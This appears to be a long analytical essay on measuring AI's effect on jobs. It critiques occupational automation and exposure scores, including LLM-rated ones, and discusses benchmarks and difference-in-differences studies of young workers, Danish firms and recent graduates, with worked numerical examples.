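The labels matter even more, since the other results depend on them. Accountants and auditors were labelled 1, although O*NET lists interviewing workers, inspecting cash and advising management among their tasks. Coelli and Borland also objected that accountants interpret information, which most people thought AI would not do. That objection was fair in 2013 but is weaker now that language models interpret financial records. Their better objection is to the question used to assign the labels, which asked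 whether computers could do the work given enough data. Thirteen of the occupations labelled 1 were non-routine desk jobs, and twelve of those involve at least an average amount of gathering information, so the question took for granted part of the work these people are paid to do.

Frey and Osborne described dexterity as an obstacle to automation, yet their probabilities of automation are higher for occupations that need more of it. Coelli and Borland suspect that the labels are again the cause, because the occupations labelled 1 needed about as much dexterity as those labelled 0. They also doubt Frey and Osborne's prediction that automation would come in two waves with a pause between them. Frey and Osborne based this on a gap in their results, where most probabilities lay close to 0 or 1. A logistic model fitted to labels that split almost evenly tends to produce such a gap whatever happens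 to technology.

### What would be a fair test of the scores

Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the cost of machines, regulation and public resistance, and the only horizon they gave was "perhaps a decade or two". They were less careful elsewhere. They described occupations with a high probability of automation as likely to be replaced "relatively soon". According to a case study for REF 2021, the UK's assessment of university research, they also helped the BBC turn their probabilities into a 2015 website called "Will a robot take your job?". Visitors who looked up their own occupation would naturally have read the result as a forecast.

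Critics therefore have some excuse for testing the study by counting jobs, but it is the wrong test. *Oops* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, noted that the US economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013 and concluded that the predicted loss of 47 per cent had not happened. But the study did not forecast total employment, and only nine of the possible twenty years had passed.

A fair test of the risk scores is to compare job growth across occupations. If automation affects employment and the scores identify the occupations it affects most, occupations with high scores should grow more slowly than those with low scores, even while total employment rises. ITIF ran a rough version of this test and found a correlation of 0.26 between risk scores and job losses, so the scores account for about 7 per cent of the variation in job losses between occupations. Employment of insurance underwriters,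 who are near the top of the risk list, grew by 16 per cent between 2013 and 2021.

Coelli and Borland ran a more careful version on 701 occupations, weighted by size, for 2013 to 2018. Taken alone, higher scores were associated with slower growth, as predicted. An occupation with a probability of 1 grew by 6.6 percentage points less over the five years than one with a probability of 0, but the scores explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in growth. As a group, the high-risk occupations still grew by about 7 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the rest.

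Coelli and Borland then tested whether the scores added anything to an older approach. Since 2003 labour economists have sorted jobs by how routine they are, meaning how far the work follows rules explicit enough to program. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 per cent in this period, while the other broad groups grew by 11 or 12 per cent. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for these groups, the difference associated with Frey and Osborne's scores shrank from 6.6 points to 2.7. With a finer index of routine work it shrank to 1.6, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The two approaches mostly identify the same workers. About 81 per cent of workers in routine desk jobs were in high-risk occupations, compared with 12 per cent of workers in other desk jobs. Frey and Osborne had argued that the older approach no longer explained enough, but for these five years their scores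 did not improve on it.

The estimate of 1.6 points is imprecise, though. Its standard error is 4.2, so the data are consistent with high-scoring occupations growing almost 10 points more slowly than low-scoring ones, or nearly 7 points faster. Demand also complicates the comparison. The number of personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne put at high risk, grew from 1.14 million to over 2 million in five years. That growth counts heavily against the scores, but an ageing population needing more care would produce it whether or not machines could do some of the work.

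Michael Handel, writing for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, tested the wider literature in 2022 by tracking 27 occupations that widely cited works on automation had given as examples of jobs threatened by robots and AI, from truck drivers and cashiers to lawyers and translators. Total employment in these occupations rose from 31.2 million in 2008 to 33.5 million in 2019, and their share of all US jobs stayed at just under 21 per cent. Between 2008 and 2018, the number of interpreters and translators rose by 49 per cent and the number of customer service representatives by 32 per cent. The number of telemarketers fell by 51 per cent and the number of computer programmers by 41 per cent, but both occupations had already lost about a third of their jobs in the decade to 2009, before the advances in AI that the literature was about.

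Handel also worked out how unusual mass displacement would be. An occupation that shrinks by 25 per cent a decade loses 44 per cent of its jobs in twenty years, which is close to what people took Frey and Osborne to be predicting (Handel calls it their forecast). Between 1999 and 2018 only 15 per cent of occupations shrank that fast, and they held 9 per cent of jobs in 1999. These figures are a useful measure of what is normal, but they can't rule out a break with the past. Handel's employment data stop in 2019, before AI systems could translate, write or program as well as they do now, so they can't show what has happened to translators since.

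### Why another study found 9 per cent

*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2016) estimated that 9 per cent of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria. That year, people began citing the 9 per cent figure as a reassuring reply to the earlier estimate of 47 per cent. A follow-up also estimated 9 per cent for the United States.

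Arntz and colleagues argued that people with the same job title do different things. In an article for the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016), they gave the example of bookkeeping and auditing clerks. Frey and Osborne had put these clerks' risk at 98 per cent, although most of them do some work face to face. To account for such differences, Arntz and colleagues used an international survey in which workers report their own tasks. They estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities among US workers, and used that relationship to predict each person's risk.

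The 9 per cent therefore depends on the same 70 hand labels as the 47 per cent. It also seems to be low mainly because the survey data sort workers into only 39 broad occupational groups. Coelli and Borland concluded that this coarseness explains most of the difference, more than the variety of work inside each occupation, which was the reason Arntz and colleagues gave.

Suppose a group contains two equally large occupations with automation risks of 0.95 and 0.25. With a high-risk cut-off of 0.7, Frey and Osborne's method would classify half of the group's workers as high risk. If the survey data don't distinguish the two occupations, a model will predict a risk of about 0.6 for everyone and classify nobody as high risk. This averaging lowers the count of high-risk jobs even though the workers' tasks are no harder to automate.

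Frey made a similar complaint about a 2018 OECD study, which reused his and Osborne's labels, allowed for variation within occupations and put 10 per cent of US jobs at high risk. He told the New Statesman (2020) that his own study was still "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", though "prediction" is a surprising word for a study that was not meant to predict employment. He also said that the OECD had never published a chart showing that variation within occupations explained the gap, and he was right to ask for one. It is sensible to think that scoring whole occupations exaggerates the risk, but neither 9 nor 10 per cent is a good measure of how much.

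### Halving the time a task takes

Frey and Osborne asked whether a computer could do a whole job. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, researchers began asking about single tasks. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study led by a team at OpenAI, covered the tasks in O*NET. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, judged whether a language model could cut the time each task takes by at least half without making the result worse.

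A task counts as 1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, and as one half if the saving depends on extra software built around the model or on the ability to interpret images. Other tasks count as 0, and an occupation's score is the weighted average of its tasks' scores. By this measure, 80 per cent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of tasks exposed, and 19 per cent were in occupations with at least half exposed. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, call these the most widely cited estimates on the subject.

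A paralegal might have ten tasks that each take a tenth of her time. If four tasks score 1, four score one half and two score 0, her occupation's exposure is 0.6. If a chatbot exactly halves the time she spends on the first four, she saves 20 per cent of her working week. If her firm also buys the extra software, and it halves the time she spends on the next four, she saves 40 per cent. An exposure score of 0.6 can therefore mean a time saving of 20 per cent, with the paralegal still doing part of every task.

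Giving half a point to tasks that need extra software is also a choice. The paralegal's score would fall to 0.4 if those tasks counted for nothing and rise to 0.8 if they counted in full. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), the MIT researchers Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi tried every weight between 0 and 1 on their own updated index. With a weight of one half, the version they had adjusted to match real use of Claude counted fewer exposed workers than Eloundou and colleagues had, but with a weight of 0 it counted more. They describe the weight as a decision "that no data can settle", because it depends on how much credit to give now for software that nobody has built yet.

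The new scores overturned much of Frey and Osborne's ranking of knowledge work. In 2013 they expected automation to affect mainly low-paid workers with little education. They put lawyers, managers, scientists and most people in the arts and media at low risk because computers lacked creative and social intelligence, and they thought computers were unlikely to gain these abilities within a decade or two. That was a prediction about what computers could do, and language models made much of it wrong within ten years. Under the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues, occupations that need more education tend to be more exposed, which makes it hard to use the 2013 and 2023 scores together in one argument.

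A single score per occupation also hides differences between career stages. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which applied a similar measure to job advertisements, found that exposure differed by seniority within the same occupation and changed over time. An average across seniority levels is therefore little help in assessing entry-level jobs.

### When AI models do the rating

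Having people rate almost 19,000 tasks is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested how much the choice of model matters. They gave three newer models the 2023 rubric and identical task descriptions, then compared the ratings with one another and with GPT-4's. Average exposure was 3.6 times as high for the highest-scoring model as for the lowest, and agreement between models fell as low as 57 per cent.

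According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the study used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, whose estimates of the share of the average job's tasks exposed to AI ranged from 14 to 51 per cent. One model rated 3 per cent of occupations as high risk, and another rated 51 per cent that way. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), however, Yin herself presents 14 and 51 per cent as the share of occupations with high exposure. Northwestern's version is probably correct, because the study reports a 3.6-fold gap in average exposure, and 51 divided by 14 is 3.6.

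The choice of AI model to rate exposure also affects conclusions about jobs. When Yin and colleagues linked the scores to employment in US counties, one model's ratings implied that exposure significantly reduced employment, while another's implied a small increase that could have been chance. Yin's column describes the second result as a prediction of employment gains, which is stronger than the study supports. Still, two economists could apply the same method to the same counties and reach conflicting conclusions because they used different models.

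The same language model can label a task's exposure to AI differently depending on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) found that changing only this setting, from 0 to 1, altered the labels of more than 20 per cent of tasks. Fewer than 1.6 per cent of labels changed when each model also received news reports and research abstracts about what AI could currently do and had to reason step by step. Consistent labels can still be wrong, and news about AI may make a model consistently too optimistic. But the labels made with evidence also matched people's real use of Claude somewhat better.

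The 2023 rubric may be partly responsible for the instability. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different rubric, which starts with whether a task is physical, and had three 2026 models from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer of GLM rate 17,951 tasks. Their average scores for occupations were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. Newer models using a tighter rubric can evidently agree on the overall level of exposure.

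The same study compared its scores with those of Eloundou and colleagues. The correlation was about 0.92 across all tasks, but fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 among the tasks left after each model had removed the physical ones. Most of the apparent agreement thus comes from the easy distinction between physical and office work. The two rubrics measure different things, so their scores need not match. Still, the lower correlation is the relevant one for a person choosing between accountancy and law, because both are desk jobs.

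### One score or many

If no single score is reliable, a combination might do better. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, compared twelve scores, including those of Frey and Osborne, Arntz and colleagues, and Eloundou and colleagues. They also measured a different outcome, arguing that employment figures are a poor guide to who loses a job. An occupation can grow while many of the people in it are laid off, for instance if firms replace them with workers who know the new technology.

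They collected monthly records for 2010 to 2020 from every state's unemployment-insurance office. The records list the last occupation of each person on benefits. Their measure, unemployment risk, is the number of recipients from an occupation divided by the total number of recipients and employed workers in that occupation. If 50 former clerks receive benefits in a state where 950 clerks have jobs, the risk is 5 per cent. Unemployment risk was almost unrelated to whether the occupation's share of employment was rising or falling (correlation −0.13).

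Individual scores explained little of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations, states and months. Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1 per cent, and the best, from Arntz and colleagues, explained 10.7 per cent. All twelve together explained 29.8 per cent. Frank and colleagues then built a baseline from education, skills, state, year and season, which explained 57.4 per cent by itself. Adding the scores raised this to 75.5 per cent. They took the increase as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment.

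There are two reasons to doubt that interpretation. First, the unemployment records sort workers into broad occupational groups, and the official US classification has only 23. Twelve scores are enough to describe most of the differences between 23 groups, including differences unrelated to AI, such as the seasonal layoffs of builders. Controls for skills and education remove some of these differences but probably not all. Second, the study used a 2023 score for exposure to language models to help explain unemployment between 2010 and 2020, before any employer could have replaced anyone with ChatGPT. If that score helps to predict unemployment in those years, it must be capturing something else about the occupations. When the twelve scores were combined, higher exposure to language models went with lower unemployment risk.

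The combination therefore better predicts which workers end up on benefits, which helps states plan retraining, but it does not isolate the effect of AI. Later studies that apply the scores to surveys and payrolls since 2022 have the same limitation. For example, Gan (2026), *Execution and Evaluation*, found that employment fell more steeply with exposure in 2022–2025 than during the pandemic, but could not establish that AI was the cause.

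### Testing the machines instead of the job descriptions

An exposure score is a judgment based on a one-sentence description of a task in a database. Researchers can also test AI systems on the work itself. These tests are easy to repeat with each new model, whereas economists were still using the 2023 exposure scores in 2026.

The best-known test of AI on office work is OpenAI's GDPval. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations supplied assignments based on their own work, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 did so in 83 per cent.

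The Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), tests AI agents on whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, many of them in design, video and architecture. Lund and colleagues report that the best agents completed only 2.5 per cent of the projects acceptably when the index launched in late 2025. That result is now dated, since by November 2026 Hinchcliffe was describing AI systems that finished entire remote-work projects unaided. Still, the best AI systems had come close to professionals on GDPval within weeks of failing nearly every project in the index. GDPval's assignments come with a complete brief and the necessary files, and most end in a document. The freelance projects were longer, used more kinds of files and counted as done only if a client would accept them.

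METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. For the best public models, the horizon rose from about an hour in early 2025 to well over a working day in 2026. A model with a ten-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take skilled people ten hours, so the horizon is not the length of work a model can be trusted to do unsupervised.

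AI failures matter less if someone can catch them quickly. Suppose an accountant spends 40 per cent of her time on assignments like GDPval's, each of which used to take seven hours. An AI system now drafts them, and she spends an hour checking each draft and redoes the 17 per cent that are worse than her own work would have been. An assignment then takes her 2.2 hours on average. Her whole job takes only about 27 per cent fewer hours for the same output, even though the AI does at least as well as she would on five assignments in six, because the other 60 per cent of her work is unchanged. If checking took four hours, the saving would fall to about 10 per cent.

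As in the tax office, the effect on jobs then depends on demand. Her firm would need as many accountants as before only if clients bought nearly 40 per cent more work. GDPval does not measure what clients would do, or the other 60 per cent of her job, which might include noticing that a client needs advice, getting missing invoices from him and answering for the accounts if they are wrong. AI systems may well learn to do more of these things. Gan separates producing a first draft from judging whether it is correct, and in tests like GDPval human professionals still do the judging.

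People also have to use the system before it can displace anyone. Mouchel and colleagues, in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, matched O*NET tasks to Anthropic's records of Claude use, and only 7.6 per cent of the tasks showed enough use at work to be counted. The real share for AI must be higher, because the records leave out other companies' products, tasks that people rarely bring to Claude, and any task that the 2023 rubric had rated as unexposed.

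## Telling AI's effect apart from everything else

In Handel's figures, the number of US interpreters and translators rose by 49 per cent between 2008 and 2018, while translation software improved greatly. This does not show whether the software reduced demand for translators, because without it their number might have risen by 30 per cent or by 70. A fall in employment is just as hard to interpret, since a consultancy that employs fewer juniors after buying an AI system may also have lost its largest client that year.

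AI's effect on employment is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without AI, which economists call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so anyone who says AI destroyed or created a certain number of jobs has estimated one, often without explaining how. Monthly job figures do not include it. As Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?*, if the tech sector loses 57,000 jobs in a year, that does not mean AI coding agents displaced 57,000 software developers.

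### Comparing two changes

Economists often estimate the counterfactual with a method called difference-in-differences. They pick a group that AI should affect and a group that it should leave alone, and subtract the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one. Suppose a city has these numbers of junior workers:

| | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior accountants (high exposure to AI) | 1,040 | 1,000 | 950 |
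| Junior care workers (low exposure to AI) | 910 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

In the four years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the number of accountants fell by 5 per cent, from 1,000 to 950, and the number of care workers rose by 10 per cent, so the difference-in-differences estimate is minus 15 percentage points. A researcher could also calculate that there would have been 1,100 accountants if their number had grown at the same rate as care workers, and that 950 is 14 per cent below that. Published studies use both methods.

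The estimate is right only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, which is called the parallel-trends assumption. The groups can differ in size, pay and kind of work, as long as nothing except AI changes their relative growth. Nobody can check that directly for the years after 2022, but researchers can check whether the groups grew at the same rate before then. In this city they did not, because the number of accountants fell by 4 per cent between 2018 and 2022 while the number of care workers rose by 10 per cent. Accountants were already falling behind care workers at almost the same pace before ChatGPT existed, which a table starting in 2022 would not show. AI can therefore explain only about one point of the 15.

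The method also gives the wrong estimate if AI affects the comparison group. If an accountancy graduate cannot find a post and becomes a care worker, there is one fewer accountant and one more care worker, so the gap between the groups grows by two jobs although only one job has gone. If AI reduced employment in both groups equally, the estimate would be zero.

### Young workers in US payroll records

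The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), compares young people in different jobs using monthly records from ADP, which handles the payroll of about one in six US workers. It divides occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and follows employment at each age from late 2022 to September 2025. In the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 6 per cent, while employment of older workers rose by 6 to 9 per cent.

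Those figures could mean that firms with many young programmers were doing badly. The researchers therefore compared workers inside the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that hits the whole firm equally. Young workers in exposed occupations still showed a 16 per cent relative decline, while older workers showed no statistically significant change. The comparison doesn't remove shocks that hit some jobs in a firm harder than others, such as a rise in interest rates that makes managers cancel software projects but keep their receptionists.

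*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarises the results from records extended to June 2026. Its 19 per cent gap comes from a simpler calculation than the earlier 16 per cent. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81, or 19 per cent below 1. On this measure the gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, which may include people who would otherwise have become programmers.

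The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Base pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer several reasons to suspect AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but held steady or rose where they mostly use it to help with their work. Employment also fell in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and rose among experienced workers whose jobs depend on knowledge gained through practice.

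The 2026 revision also weakens two claims in the 2025 version. In 2025 the researchers reported that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before language models, and that differences in education did not drive the results. They now find some divergence before generative AI came into wide use, and a smaller gap once they account for education. The gap is also larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys, and the comparison of workers within firms is now more sensitive to technical choices. They call their findings descriptive and say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

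Using government records, Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, similarly found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12.4 per cent in exposed groups of industries and states, and attributed up to a quarter of the fall to interest-rate policy. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports this result and also finds that young workers in exposed jobs fell behind during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI chatbots existed. The US was not in a recession between 2022 and 2026, so the earlier pattern doesn't explain the recent fall, but it shows that young workers in these jobs can lose ground for reasons other than AI.

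The starting date is also a problem. In the raw payroll figures, the decline begins in late 2022 and early 2023, before many firms could have reorganised around ChatGPT. In a follow-up note in February 2026, the Stanford researchers found that the decline only becomes statistically detectable in 2024 once they adjust for changes at each firm. That date fits AI better, but it also means something else probably caused part of the earlier fall.

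Even if AI caused the whole gap, national employment would barely change. If 3 per cent of US workers are aged 22 to 25 and in highly exposed jobs, a 19 per cent shortfall among them lowers total employment by less than 0.6 per cent. The ADP payroll results are therefore compatible with McCrory's steady national figures. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Johnston and Makridis found that employment grew more in exposed sectors up to 2024. This is also compatible with the ADP results, because a sector can grow while its firms hire fewer beginners.

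### Danish firms that use AI and firms that don't

If AI is causing the fall in junior jobs, the fall should be larger at firms that have adopted AI, but exposure scores cannot identify those firms. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tested this prediction in Denmark, where the national statistics office can link workers' survey answers to official records of their pay, hours and employer. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, lawyers, journalists and software developers. Its latest round, in late 2024, included 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces.

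One study compared people who used AI chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Earnings and hours changed by the same amount in both groups, and the estimates rule out an average increase or decrease of more than 2 per cent. Users changed jobs more often than non-users. Earnings for those who switched occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but there were too few of them to change the average noticeably.

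Humlum and Vestergaard then compared employers. Employment of young people in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark, as it had in the United States, but it had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Hiring, dismissals and total pay did not differ either, even at workplaces that also bought their own chatbots and trained their staff. They conclude that firms' adoption of AI chatbots did not drive the decline. This is the most direct evidence against the AI explanation, because they tested the link between chatbot use and jobs, which exposure studies have to assume.

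The first of four possible objections is that the comparison firms used AI too. At workplaces that did nothing to encourage it, 40 per cent of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7 per cent used one every day. Daily use was 28 per cent at the most active workplaces. If any effect on jobs were proportional to daily use, the comparison would still pick up three quarters of it, so AI use at the comparison firms could shrink the measured effect but not hide a large one.

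A second objection is that firms may affect one another. If a firm uses AI to take customers from a rival that does not, the job losses happen at the rival. A third is that employers may have stopped hiring beginners because they expect AI to improve, like the executives Axios described. Junior jobs would then fall both at firms that use AI and at firms that don't, as they did in Denmark, and AI would still be the reason.

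The last objection is that the Danish records end in December 2024, when AI systems could do much less unsupervised work than they can now. Humlum and Vestergaard describe the lack of any effect on pay and hours as an early stage and do not claim that it will last. They did find plenty of change in the work itself, such as new tasks checking AI output. In RFBerlin's summary of the study, Humlum warns that anyone who looks only at headline employment and wage figures will miss a transformation already under way.

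### The graduates of summer 2026

The stronger AI systems of 2025 and 2026 should have affected people looking for a first job in 2026. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the Current Population Survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who have left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so the paper compares summer 2026 with the four previous summers.

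Young graduates' unemployment did not spike, nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added people who said they wanted a job but were not actively looking for one, whom official figures leave out. Including them raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely.

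*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper that the US Census Bureau published the same month, seems to contradict this. It compares graduates by the subject they studied. New graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and they earned 13 per cent less, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

Both results can be right. Fairlie and Wu averaged over all graduates. If a fifth of graduates studied the most exposed subjects, and only their employment rate fell, by 5 percentage points, the average would fall by one point. The survey probably reaches only about a thousand such graduates a month, so it could easily miss a change of that size. Fairlie and Wu also measured unemployment, which doesn't count a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop.

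Fairlie and Wu's comparison with earlier summers could also hide an effect. The gap for young workers in the ADP records had already reached 15 per cent by July 2025. If AI caused that gap, it was already holding back graduates in some of the summers Fairlie and Wu used as their baseline, so the 2026 figure would look normal even if AI was still reducing graduates' chances. Fairlie and Wu acknowledge that choosing a base year is difficult, mainly because of the pandemic. Their comparison with older graduates assumes that AI does not affect the older group, which the ADP records suggest is true.

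The Census result may also reflect a correction in tech hiring. Computing is one of the subjects most exposed to AI, and technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks that the new research strengthens the case that AI played a part, but that the hiring correction remains a possible cause.

### The pandemic years

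The pandemic can create an apparent AI effect where there is none, as well as complicate the choice of a base year. In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, Ogut and Yin (2026) matched six exposure scores to almost nine million responses to the American Community Survey, a large government survey, from 2015 to 2024. With five of the scores, employment fell in more exposed occupations after 2022. With the sixth, based on the wording of patents, employment rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. Ogut and Yin left out the sixth score because it seems to measure something different, and combined the other five into an estimate of −0.239, with a standard error of 0.090.

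Ogut and Yin then found that exposed occupations had not moved in parallel with the rest before 2022. Exposed occupations gained employment in 2020 and 2021, when professional work moved online and many other jobs stopped. When they removed the pandemic years, the estimate changed from −0.239 to 0.042, with a standard error of 0.114, and so no longer showed a fall.

Suppose employment in exposed occupations, relative to all others, is 100 from 2015 to 2019, rises to 105 in 2020 and 2021, and returns to 100 from 2022 on. The average for 2015 to 2022 is 101.25, so a researcher who compares the years before and after the end of 2022 will find a loss of 1.25 points, even though relative employment has only returned to its 2015–2019 level.

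Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that, in their data, young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall took them below it. The two findings do not conflict directly, because Ogut and Yin studied workers aged 16 to 64 up to 2024, and an average over all ages could hide losses among beginners. Their estimate without the pandemic years is also imprecise, and the data are consistent with values from about −0.18 to 0.27. Ogut and Yin do not interpret any of these estimates as AI's causal effect, since their main purpose was to reconcile the exposure scores.

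### How much a null result rules out

Researchers who find no effect on employment often write as if they had shown it is small. Meng and Chen asked how large an effect their data could have missed. Surveys suggest that employed Americans spent 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and that this saved them 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours. If employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, the country would have lost the same share of its jobs, or roughly 2 to 3.5 million. Total employment changes by that much for many other reasons.

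The Yale Budget Lab compared occupations more and less exposed to AI and found no clear effect on employment. Meng and Chen recalculated the comparison and found that the data are consistent with anything from no job losses to a loss of about 0.39 hours of work for every hour spent with AI. Workers estimate that an hour spent with AI saves them about 0.36 of an hour, so the data are also consistent with employers having turned all the time saved into job losses. A second comparison, based on work by Chandar, gave the same answer with a wider margin.

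This calculation assumes, among other things, that workers use AI in proportion to their occupation's score, and Meng and Chen acknowledge that they made some of their choices after seeing the results. Their upper limit is also very close to the benchmark, so slightly better data could rule out the extreme case. But their argument undermines the sceptics' common claim that a statistically insignificant result is good evidence that AI is harmless. Such a result is weak evidence when the effect is small and the survey is noisy. A falling graph is also weak evidence of harm.

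### The 1.5 million missing jobs

A counterfactual can also come from extending a past trend. In November 2026 two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had kept to its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives actual white-collar employment as about 31.9 million, compared with about 33.4 million on that trend. "White-collar" here covers about a fifth of US workers, far fewer than Anthropic's 62 per cent.

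The 31.9 million is a count, but the 33.4 million depends on the growth trend the researchers assume. Small changes in that trend make a large difference because they accumulate over about seven years, from the end of 2019 to late 2026. The table also uses Irwin and Brown's report that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

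| Assumed path without the cause of the shortfall | Expected jobs | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at its 2005–19 pace | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| Growth a third of a percentage point a year slower from 2020 | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
| Growth two thirds of a point a year slower from 2020 | 31.9 million | none |
| Same growth as the rest of the economy since April 2023 | 33.7 million | 1.8 million |
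| No growth since April 2023 | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |

There is an argument for each assumption. The years 2005 to 2019 include a severe recession, so a trend fitted only to the expansion after it would probably be steeper and give more missing jobs. But the US may need fewer new jobs than it used to. RBC, a Canadian bank, noted that US employers had added only 26,000 jobs a month, growth of about 0.2 per cent, over a year in which unemployment still fell slightly. When the number of people looking for work grows that slowly, a trend from years of faster growth will overstate how many jobs to expect.

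None of the rows shows how many of the missing jobs were lost to AI. The researchers suggest that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The end of the boom can explain why employment fell from its peak, but not, by itself, why it ended up below its earlier path. Interest rates or AI could explain that. The subtitle that the Burning Glass Institute gives the report is less cautious, and begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

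The report also makes a comparison closer to a difference-in-differences. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of vacancies in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average for 2021 to 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. That pattern is consistent with AI replacing beginners, but the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, which was especially strong in technology. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as Ogut and Yin's estimate before they removed the pandemic years.

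### Layoffs that wait for a recession

Even a correct estimate for 2026 could be a poor guide to 2030 if firms do not replace people at a steady pace. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, expects AI to displace up to 9 per cent of workers, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3 per cent. He also found that earlier technologies had replaced people mostly during recessions, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, held steady while the economy grew. It dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not return to its earlier level.

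Briggs also studied 25 occupations that technology had disrupted. For every percentage point that national unemployment rose, employment in them fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years. A firm that can do without some of its clerks may keep them while business is good, because dismissals are unpleasant and reorganising takes time, and then cut them when it has to save money. Routine jobs are also more vulnerable to recessions because people buy fewer factory goods. That fall in demand can explain why the jobs disappeared, but not why they did not come back.

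Goldman's estimate of how many workers AI could displace has changed. In August 2025 Briggs and a colleague put it at 6 to 7 per cent, within a range of 3 to 14 per cent. By June 2026 Briggs had raised it to about 9 per cent, or 15 million workers over a decade, although he still assumed that AI would raise productivity by 15 per cent. He described these workers in June as people who would be "reallocated to new positions" and in October as displaced. The bank had earlier expected unemployment to rise by only about half a point, which can be consistent with the higher displacement figure if people spend only a short time out of work.

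If AI displaces 15 million people evenly over ten years, 1.5 million lose their jobs each year. If each needs six months to find another, about 750,000 are out of work at any time, which is 0.4 per cent of the labour force. The same total displacement would cause more unemployment if half of the 15 million lost their jobs during a two-year recession and needed a year to find work. About 3.75 million people would then be unemployed because of AI at any time, or 2.2 per cent of the labour force, on top of those the recession itself put out of work.

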